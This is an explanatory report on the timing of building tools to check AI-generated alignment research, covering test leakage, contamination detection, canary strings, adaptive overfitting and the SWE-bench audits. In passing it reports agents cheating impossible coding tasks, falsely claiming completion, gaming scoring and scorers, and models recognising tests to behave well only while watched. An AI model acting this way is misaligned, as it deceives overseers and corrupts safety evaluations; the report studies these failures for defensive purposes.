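# The risk that tools for checking AI-generated alignment research go out of date or leak if built too early

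## What would be built, and the case for and against building it early

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. People did almost all of it until recently, but AI agents, which are language models that run code and carry out long tasks with little supervision, have begun to do some of it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers expect to hand over an increasing amount. Research that agents largely carry out themselves is called automated alignment research. Someone still has to check whether the results are correct, and the test sets, analysis tools and trained reviewers used for this make up the verification infrastructure. When to build it is an open question, because a test can leak, and a tool can go out of date, before there is much research to check.

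One result from April 2026 shows what the checking involves. Agents that Wen, Qiu and colleagues built from Anthropic's Claude model found a way to train a strong model on the flawed teaching of a weaker one. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the method recovered 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do, while methods tuned by two human researchers recovered 23%. The claim of interest was that the method helps people supervise models more capable than themselves, and a score on one small pair of models cannot establish that. The team also tested the method on maths and coding tasks the agents had not seen, where it worked to different degrees, and on a production model, where it brought no statistically significant improvement. They caught and disqualified entries that gamed the scoring.

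### Three components

A test set is a collection of tasks for which the builders know the right answer or have a scoring rule. Some test sets measure the agent, for instance by giving it an impossible task and recording whether it cheats. Others measure what the agent produces. If an agent claims to have stopped a model from flattering its users, for example, a set of questions that invite flattery can show whether it has. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, suggests also using research problems that people solved after the agent's training data ends. These problems have known solutions that the agent has not seen, though a later model may well have.

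A held-out test is one that its owners keep from those who develop or optimise the system it will evaluate. Leakage, or contamination, occurs when test content or information about it reaches the system being tested or the agent whose work is being reviewed. Saturation occurs when the best systems score so close to a test's maximum that their scores no longer separate them. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and a test can lack it from the start. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a case in which Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of a model), although the checkpoint showed a strong propensity to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

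Analysis tools are software for finding out how a model arrived at its output. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is a small network that researchers train on one model's internal activity to split that activity into features people can interpret. Other tools scan the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Both kinds depend to some extent on the model's architecture, the design of its computation. The usual architecture today is a transformer that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

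Reviewers are people who can read an agent's experiment and see what is wrong with it. It is not obvious how to identify them. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed a blind test, in which safety researchers would receive faulty AI outputs, or a faulty model, and try to catch the flaws. Its author now thinks the proposal mostly does not work in its current form.

### Why the checking is hard

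Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success on which experts agree. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the quality of an output. Fuzziness does little harm where people judge well anyway. For example, people recognise a picture of a bus even though hardly anyone could specify what makes it one. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement of them is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks hard to supervise.

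Alignment research contains many such tasks because researchers cannot safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Instead, they measure proxies, such as answers in honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models, and then have to judge how informative those proxies are. Capabilities research, which tries to make models more able, has a tighter feedback loop because researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust it and repeat.

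On this account, the end product of an automated programme is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation of agent is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor. An error at one step can therefore damage every later step.

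Such an assessment combines many pieces of evidence, and correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the new agent is not scheming, but all assume the same framework for understanding how agents behave. To illustrate with numbers that are not theirs, suppose the agent is initially as likely to be scheming as not, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it is not scheming. Ten independent results would shift the odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, leaving a probability of scheming of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared framework is wrong, in which case the ten results provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or roughly 5%. This is about fifty times higher, even though the papers' only mistake would be the assumption they share.

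Human researchers can go wrong in the same ways. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research are likely to be harder to spot:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Developers train agents on human approval, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers tend to miss.
- **Alien mistakes.** An agent might name an evaluation file `scheming_test.py`, which gives away the purpose of the test to the model under test. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer is unlikely to look for it.
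- **Correlated research.** Agents share weights, training processes and data, and may repeat one mistake across many papers.
- **Volume.** A larger body of evidence leaves more room for hidden correlations, and reviewers under pressure to keep up catch less.
- **Arguments that people cannot follow.** Solutions for very capable systems may rest on concepts that no human reviewer can evaluate.

These are mostly predictions. The measurements in the paper are of cruder failures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. They also expect the reviewers' job to change. Early on, people set the targets and judge how far the agents' results generalise. Later, the agents propose new lines of research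 and their own metrics, and people act more like a funding body evaluating the results of a grant. A flaw in an agent's metric would then spread to all the research that optimises against it.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that evaluation may be what holds automated alignment research back. When developers have a good evaluation signal, they can train on it directly, or experiment and keep what works. When evaluation is poor, they may get research that plays to the evaluator's biases (sycophancy), cheats the measure (reward hacking), or leaves them unsure what to think. An evaluator can examine the output or the process that produced it. People normally rely on both with a human colleague, since they read the paper and also have reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right. That second kind of evidence is harder to get for an AI system,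 so evaluators have to rely more on the output unless analysis tools can make up for the missing evidence.

Carlsmith thinks the severity of this problem depends on the type of research. In some work, the evaluator only has to check whether a number went up. Other work, in which he includes much alignment research, resembles ordinary science, where people can test opinions with experiments and mathematics and have a fairly strong record of telling good work from bad. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying new threats or drawing up an overall safety case, and people must evaluate it mostly by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then using large amounts of it to improve the methods for evaluating the conceptual work.

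Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about experimental work, because people must still use proxies to infer what the results imply about alignment. This disagreement affects when to build the tools. If Carlsmith is right, people need to prepare enough infrastructure to check experiments, and automated researchers can then help build much of the rest. If the inference from proxies is already unreliable, their help would rest on research that nobody has been able to check properly.

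### The objection to building early

The objection uses three more terms. The arrival date is the uncertain date at which AI agents begin producing enough alignment research to need this infrastructure. The decay rate is the share of its remaining usefulness that a finished component loses each month. The half-life is the time the component takes to lose half its usefulness. A component that loses 5% a month has a half-life of about 13.5 months, and one that loses 20% a month has a half-life of about three months.

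1. Each component decays. Test sets leak or saturate, developers abandon the kind of model that an analysis tool fits, and reviewers learn to judge kinds of research that agents may stop producing.
2. Decay is fast compared with the wait until the arrival date. After two years, a component that loses 5% a month keeps about 29% of its usefulness, and one that loses 20% a month keeps less than 1%.
3. Nobody can cheaply repair what has decayed.
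4. Later building will be cheaper, because AI systems will do much of the labour, or better informed, because builders will know what they have to check.

Therefore most of the effort that people put in now goes to waste, and they should wait.

The argument for waiting is much weaker if repair is cheap, because an owner can then build early and maintain what they built. But falling costs favour waiting even for a component that never decays. The whole argument assumes that a late start will still finish in time.

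No published work appears to state the objection in full, and the version above combines points from different writers. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research comes closest. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), he expects that AI systems as good at safety research as top human researchers will "bitter-lesson" almost all the preparation he recommends. The phrase refers to a common observation in AI that general methods with more computing power overtake hand-made ones. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, likewise expects some current work to be obsolete soon. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that people who can wait and have the work done with less effort later are free to do other things meanwhile. A forum comment, *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?*, uses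 rough figures to argue that doing ten small projects in six months, then one big project that automation has cut to two months, will often be better than spending seven months on the big project alone. The comment makes an exception for big projects on which much later work depends.

The general argument about timing is older. Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, called the problem nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less clearly people can see it, and the more likely they are to work on the wrong part of it or without tools that will exist later. He thought it plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. That figure supports the objection less than it seems to, because it was Ord's judgement, made without data, about a wait of 25 to 35 years.

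The objection holds only if components decay quickly and take a lot of time or money to repair. None of these writers argues that repairs would take that much, and none measures how fast tests, tools or reviewers' skills decay.

### The lead-time case for starting now

Lead time is the time from starting to build a component to having it ready for use. The opposing argument has three premises.

1. Components take long to prepare, and AI labour shortens the lead time only in part.
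2. The arrival date is uncertain and may come before a late start could finish.
3. Being unready is costly, because flawed research may then pass as sound and support the deployment of a dangerous system.

Therefore people should start before they know when they will need the infrastructure.

Hobbhahn argues that some preparation takes a long time, though in the same post he expects most preparation to be superseded. AI labour speeds up thinking and coding, but hardware, an organisation's habits and a company's willingness to set aside computing power can each take months or years to change. Reviewers are probably more like these slow-changing things than test sets are, since people learn at their own pace. Hobbhahn also wants metrics ready in advance, because researchers will have to choose among thousands of AI-generated proposals with little time to understand any of them, and the agents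 may be gaming the metric. A commenter on his post guesses that setting up the infrastructure to use current models could take over two years, though this guess is about doing automated research, not specifically checking it.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that experts disagree too much about the arrival date for anyone to plan around a single year, and that those who wait for certainty will be left with only the bluntest responses. He recommends some hedging against an early date. He also advises less enthusiasm for approaches tailored to the specifics of today's world, which gives some support to the objection to building early.

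Bowkis and colleagues, and Carlsmith, support the lead-time case most when they describe what could go wrong if the tools aren't ready. Other sciences correct their errors by repeated testing. Physicists believed for decades in a luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light, and gave it up after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. In alignment research, an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to the deployment of a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake. Carlsmith compares this with capabilities research, where a failed training run costs money and the team tries again.

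Another argument supports training reviewers early. The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two models. In the additive model, human and AI research add up, so what people learn now matters little once agents do most of the work. In the multiplicative model, the bottleneck is people's ability to direct and judge the agents, so human understanding multiplies what the agents produce, and expertise acquired today is far more valuable later. Ord's 2014 essay also supports starting early, since it counts education among the investments that are most valuable when made early. Neither piece shows that a reviewer's skills will still fit the research that agents eventually produce.

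Both arguments can rest on true facts. Hobbhahn accepts that most early work will be superseded but still wants a head start of at least a few months or years, so that each AI system can help make the next one safer as soon as it exists. Similarly, Forethought says that scaffolding (the software developers put around a model to make it better at a task) can be worth building even if the next model makes it obsolete, provided that it helps during a critical period or helps produce something lasting, such as good data. Decay is a reason to wait only if the component would do little good before it decayed. A long lead time for one component also doesn't justify starting all of them early. A reviewer who needs two years of training has to start early, but a test set that takes two months to write can wait for a clearer sign of what agents will produce, if that sign comes more than two months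 before the test set is needed.

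## How test material leaks

Leakage is the most familiar way for a test set to decay, and its effect depends on which system receives the material. For example, if the model being tested was trained on the earlier questions that invite flattery, it may answer them well but still flatter people elsewhere.

The material can also reach the agent whose research a lab is judging. Even if the model that the agent trains has never seen the questions, the agent can fit its training method to them, either on purpose or just by keeping whichever changes raised the score. The material can also reach an AI reviewer, a language model that the lab uses to check research. The lab has to test this reviewer, for example by giving it papers with known flaws. If the papers and their later corrections were in its training data, it will look more competent than it is. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large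 Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) presents AI judges as a way to avoid contamination, but adds that the judges' preferences may be contaminated too. Most measurements concern the model being tested. The best evidence about agents comes from the statistics of reused data, and there is hardly any evidence about reviewers.

Cheng and colleagues define contamination as an overlap between training data and test data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, use a wider definition, which covers any information about the answers that reaches a system other than through the ability being tested. Keeping a test private stops its items from entering the training data, but it doesn't keep out the public documents that the items came from, answers that became public later, or question patterns that are already common there. It also doesn't stop an agent from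 finding the answers while it takes the test.

### Exact copies in training data

Test items get into training data when web pages quote them, when developers generate synthetic data from benchmark problems, or when a public dataset includes the test portion of a benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, lists all three routes and describes a common defence. The developers searched their training data for any run of eight consecutive tokens that also occurs in a test item, and extended each match as far as it went. They searched for items from 208 benchmarks and deleted the matching documents for the 18 on which they report results. The highest match rate they found in any part of the data was 0.026% of documents.

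Other searches measure how much of a test item overlaps with the training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes every 50-character string in the item that begins at the start of a word and calculates the share that appears in the training text. It labels the item clean if that share is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

A low rate of leaked items in the raw data can be misleading because developers train only on the documents they score highest for quality. Some of the programs that do the scoring rank benchmark questions very high, including one used by the developers of OLMo 2, according to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a suite of English and French models. If developers keep only the top 5% of documents, leaked items can become about 20 times as common in the training data, which is the largest increase such a filter can produce (1/0.05).

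In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how a model's benchmark score changes with the number of copies of the test set in its training data. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, into ordinary web text and trained a separate model from scratch on each mixture. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about the same as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum.

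The models had memorised the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell back to those of uncontaminated models, which at this size solve almost none of the problems. Scores also fell at higher temperatures, which add randomness to the choice of each token, because one stray token can be enough to throw a model off a memorised solution. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

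Small doses did more than the scores suggest. The team also measured each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is low when the model considers those solutions likely. They fitted the curve

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computing power used in training, R is the number of copies, and E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. Almost all the models that trained on even a single copy had a loss below 3.594. If the curve holds, one copy lowered the loss by more than any amount of computing power spent on clean data could. That is a long extrapolation from small models, though.

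It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest's. The 0.026% in *K2-Horizon* counts documents instead of tokens, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but real training data probably contains a much smaller share of test material. Adding more fresh text also weakened the effect of the copies. On the other hand, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and 344 million parameters is tiny by current standards.

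### Paraphrases that string matching misses

A search for matching strings misses test problems that are reworded in the training data, and *K2-Horizon* acknowledges that its search will not find paraphrased or translated items. Such items can still raise scores. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a 13-billion-parameter model reached the level of GPT-4 after training on reworded test items.

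Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of benchmark problems, which are texts with equivalent content but different wording. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. They searched 1% of the data from the main stage of training and all the data from fine-tuning, the later stage that shapes how a model responds. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and found the texts whose embeddings were closest to each benchmark problem. For two programming benchmarks, a language model then judged which of these texts were duplicates.

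In MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, every problem had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest matches. In CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, 77.5% did. Checking only the closest match would have lowered the CodeForces figure to 28.4%, so these rates depend heavily on how many matches are checked. The team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, even though Olmo 3's developers use ZebraLogic to evaluate the model. They found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries with program-generated plots.

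The team then fine-tuned the model on duplicates of half the MuSR problems and tested it on both halves. Training on exact copies raised its score from 66.0% to 87.9% on the half it had seen and 87.3% on the other half. Training on reworded duplicates produced scores between 85.7% and 87.9%. On True Detective, a different test of the same kind of reasoning, the score stayed close to its original 28.3%. The model had improved on MuSR, including problems it had not seen, but not on mysteries in general.

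Other benchmarks gave different results. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles produced almost no gain. Reworded MBPP tasks raised the score on a separate coding test, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a real improvement in programming.

A further experiment tried to use a realistic proportion of duplicates. The researchers had estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. At that rate, 125 MuSR problems would have 500 duplicates in a set of 10,000 examples.

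| MuSR score | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 42.8% | 40.4% |
| After clean fine-tuning | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| With duplicates: the 125 duplicated problems | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| With duplicates: the other 125 problems | 54.4% | 52.0% |

Both models improved on the duplicated problems, but only Olmo 3 also improved on the others. This is weak evidence that a realistic amount of duplication helps with the rest of a benchmark. The amount used is probably too high for many tests, since it is based on simple tasks that programmers write again and again.

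Many of the duplicates may have been written independently of the benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that people often come up with similar exercises on their own. If so, a test of common tasks has duplicates from the day it is written, and its age explains only some of them. A test with an unusual subject, such as whether an agent reports its failed experiments, may have fewer duplicates.

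Developers can also search for paraphrases. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes a search that compares each training example with every question in 30 benchmarks and shortlists the closest pairs. A language model then checks whether the example copies the question, paraphrases it, or gives away the answer or the method. The search removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the data, but these matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

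### Repeated scoring against one test

A test can leak even if nobody outside the lab reads it, because each score reveals something about the test's contents. This matters most for an agent that tries many methods and keeps the one that scores highest.

Suppose the agent has k equally good methods, and each measured score is the true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ. On average, the best measured score exceeds the true value by at most about σ√(2 ln k). To see why, let M be the largest of the k noise terms and assume that the noise is roughly normal. For any positive number λ,

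e^(λE[M]) ≤ E[e^(λM)] ≤ k · e^(λ²σ²/2).

The left-hand step is Jensen's inequality, and the right-hand step replaces the largest term with the sum of all k terms. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k).

With 200 items and a true accuracy of 80%, σ is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. If the agent scores 150 methods, the bound is about 9 points. The average excess would be about 7.5 points if the methods' errors were independent, and less if they tend to fail on the same items. A change that has no effect could therefore look like a clear improvement.

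This calculation assumes that the agent chose all 150 methods before it saw any scores. In that case, testing more methods makes the scores only slightly less accurate. Blum and Hardt (2015) give the standard bound in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions. With n test items, the probability that any of k fixed methods has a measured error more than ε away from its true error is at most 2k · exp(−2ε²n). The largest gap between measured and true error is therefore likely to be of order √(log k / n).

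Queries are adaptive when the agent looks at each score before it designs the next method. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), which began this line of work, compared adaptive queries with queries fixed in advance. The number of test items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of queries if they are fixed, but in proportion to the number of queries if they are adaptive and answered with ordinary average scores. With k adaptive queries and n test items, the worst-case error is therefore of order √(k / n). If the number of queries rises from 150 to 15,000, the error for fixed queries grows by about 40% and the worst-case error for adaptive queries grows tenfold. With 150 adaptive queries and 200 items, √(k / n) is already about 0.87, and the largest possible error is 1, so the theory guarantees almost nothing.

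Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed this effect on artificial data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples. The analyst had used those examples only to check individual attributes, but each check favoured attributes that matched the held-out labels by chance, which slightly raised the final score.

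The same paper proposes a reusable held-out set called Thresholdout, which limits how much each query reveals. If the results on the training and held-out data are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst gets a number with noise deliberately added. The permitted number of queries grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often. Blum and Hardt propose a similar rule for competitions, under which a new score is revealed only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Their rule's worst-case error is of order (log k / n)^(1/3), and they prove that no rule can do better than order √(log k / n).

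Reusing a test set often does less harm than it could in the worst case. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the submissions to one contest on the competition site Kaggle, although Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2014 that Kaggle contests frequently revealed significant overfitting to the reused test set. The worst case requires someone to exploit the scores systematically. Agents may come closer to it than people do, since they can submit far more often and developers may train them to raise the score.

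### Looking up answers during the test

An agent with tools may find the answer to a problem instead of working it out. For example, SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems taken from open-source software projects. Each problem is a fault that people have already fixed, so the project's later version history contains the solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how the research organisation guards against this when it runs the benchmark, by blocking network access and deleting all version history after the date someone reported the fault.

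This kind of leak can occur in one run of a test and not another, so the test's makers cannot guarantee that other people's scores will be free of it. Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to record with each score whether the agent had network access and whether anyone read the transcript. They audited 41 documents about evaluations and found none that addressed every kind of leak they identify, although their two outside coders often disagreed on how to apply the categories. Agents have also tried to access the scorer itself. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate problem when it changes the grade without revealing an answer.

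Blocking the network is harder to justify when the task is research, because real researchers read the literature and a test that forbids this measures a somewhat different ability. But with network access, an agent asked to reproduce a known alignment result could find the original paper online, and an AI reviewer could find published criticism of the paper it is supposed to judge.

### Descriptions that let a model recognise a test

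Describing a test in a paper or blog post without revealing any of its questions does little harm to a mathematics benchmark, but it could compromise a test of honesty, because a model that recognises that it is being tested can behave well until the test is over. Angulo and colleagues leave such recognition out of their categories because it gives the model no information about an answer. In many alignment tests, however, a model would need little else to pass.

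There is little direct evidence that published descriptions have this effect. The nearest case is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). GPT-5.2 was working on a problem from Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that the parameter had appeared in around version 4.1, a detail from Django's release notes. The missing information therefore came from a text about the software that didn't mention the benchmark. But the model was recalling an answer, so this case doesn't show that a model can learn to recognise an honesty test from a description of it.

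### Canary strings and other ways to detect a leak

People outside a company usually can't search its training data, but a canary string can partly substitute for a search. The string is a unique marker, usually a long random code, that the makers of a test put in their files. Developers can delete every document containing it before they train a model. If the trained model can still reproduce the string, at least one such document must have been in its training data, because nobody could guess the code.

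BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced canary strings in 2022. Other benchmarks, and blog posts about evaluations, have since used the same string. Several models can reproduce it, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A Google employee has said that the company does not filter on canary strings and instead removes text that contains known benchmark questions. That approach catches copies of the questions that have lost their canary string. It may miss text that discusses a test without quoting its questions, which a filter on the string would catch if the writer had included the string.

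A model can reproduce a test's canary string without having trained on the test, because the string may have come from a blog post or from another benchmark that borrowed it. A model that doesn't reproduce the string may still have trained on the questions, since someone may have copied or translated them without it, or the string may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorise it. A canary string also protects a test only if developers filter out documents that contain it. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly and that test makers also password-protect their published data.

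Cheng and colleagues sort the other detection methods by whether they need the training data, the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, or only the model's answers. Methods that examine only the finished model can fail after further training. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment on a model that had trained on leaked items and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good answers.

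A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a leaked item above a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. One detector that examines the model's own answers averaged 57.5% after 64 steps of reinforcement learning and 52.9% after 156. A detector that compares the model with a reference model still scored 88% after 64 steps. Reinforcement learning is a normal part of building reasoning models, so developers can hide a leak without meaning to.

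### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows how easily people can confuse leakage with other faults. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and has to write the fix. Hidden tests then check whether it works. Many of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each. It released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By February 2026 the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why progress had slowed.

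OpenAI already suspected memorisation, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. To test for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the original human-written fix and the hidden tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach after each reply. After every turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply revealed. GPT-5 might have given away the fix in its own questions, so a second judge checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI staff then reviewed the examples the company published.

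For at least some tasks, all three models could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. According to OpenAI, Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact fix for a task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so the probe shows that leakage happened but not how much it raised the scores.

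The best-known figure from the investigation concerns broken tests, which are a separate problem from leaks. OpenAI examined the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required a particular detail, such as a function name, that the description doesn't mention. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description leaves out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

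These faults were present when OpenAI released the benchmark, so they weren't caused by models training on it. The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that a strong model had found difficult. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. A model that failed only on those would score about 84%, so broken tests could explain much of the slowdown.

The two problems interact. A model that has memorized the original fix may reproduce the function name that a faulty test expects, so it can pass where a better programmer without that knowledge would fail. OpenAI found evidence that, for this reason, models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

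In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation and no model could produce a complete repair word for word. In July it audited SWE-bench Pro too, and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

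SWE-bench Pro lost that recommendation after about five months because of faults its tasks had from the start, not because of leakage. The case gives the objection some support, because OpenAI says that better models now make such faults easier to find, so people who build a test later may build a better one. But it is not evidence that a sound test loses value while its owner waits to use it.

### Growth with time and growth with use

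Once a test is public, people quote, paraphrase, describe and translate it, and write exercises like it. The next training run can pick up whatever has appeared since the last one. This is a reason not to build a test early if it will also be published early. A lab that writes a test in 2026 and keeps it private until 2028 avoids most of the problem, though the test may still saturate.

Keeping a test private doesn't always prevent leaks. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics benchmark that draws its questions from published case reports. A model trained on those reports can recall the answers, so the benchmark is contaminated from the start. Other tests go out of date as new models appear. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing with recently solved research problems, but the next agent's training data will probably include the solutions. This is a strong argument for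 waiting to collect such problems until shortly before they are needed.

Leakage through repeated scoring, by contrast, depends on how much a test is used. A private test can sit in storage for two years without leaking, but an agent that queries it 150 times in an afternoon may learn enough to make its scores unreliable. Use can also expose the questions. Cheng and colleagues include in their definition of contamination cases where people's interactions with a deployed model reveal test material, which could happen if a lab runs a private test through another company's service.

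Whether an agent can look up a test's answers depends on what it can access and how well it searches. Angulo and colleagues expect tests to lose validity as agents become more capable, but a test built late would be given to the same capable agents as one built early.

None of these studies tracked leakage from month to month, so they do not give the decay rate that the objection depends on. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, but that isn't a clean measure of the decay rate either. The problems and their solutions were public before the benchmark existed, and OpenAI dropped it partly because its tests were broken.

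## How tests stop telling strong systems apart

A test that never leaks can still saturate, because AI systems keep improving. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examined 60 language model benchmarks.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score models can reach in practice. If the scores are that close but well below the maximum, the benchmark has only stagnated. A stagnated benchmark still has room for higher scores, so it may become useful again when developers change how they build models, as happened when reasoning models arrived. The definition doesn't include human performance, because models can surpass it and still differ measurably from one another.

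To put a number on this, the team took the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, on a benchmark with n items. They estimated the standard error of the difference, which is the size of gap that chance alone would typically produce, and calculated

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n],

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

index = e^(−R²).

The index rises from near 0 to near 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. The team counts 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

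Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n when calculating the standard error, where the usual formula divides by n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and dividing by n would make the standard errors of the largest ones so small that those benchmarks would hardly ever count as saturated.

This choice has a large effect. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92% on a test with 400 items. The standard error is √(0.1211 / 20), or 0.078, so R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which is high. With the ordinary formula, the index would be only 0.05. The size of the test also matters. If the test had 40,000 items, the same scores would give an R of 1.22 and an index of 0.23, which is low, even though the models are just as close to a perfect score. This is partly appropriate, since a larger test can detect smaller differences.

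The √n formula can also hide real differences. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the first and fifth models are 11.4 points apart. That gap is almost nine standard errors under the ordinary formula but 1.23 under the √n formula, which is below the 1.96 that statisticians usually require.

When the team switched to the ordinary formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category on the five-category scale from very low to very high. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring category. The index is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. The ordinary formula always gives a smaller standard error, so it can only lower the count.

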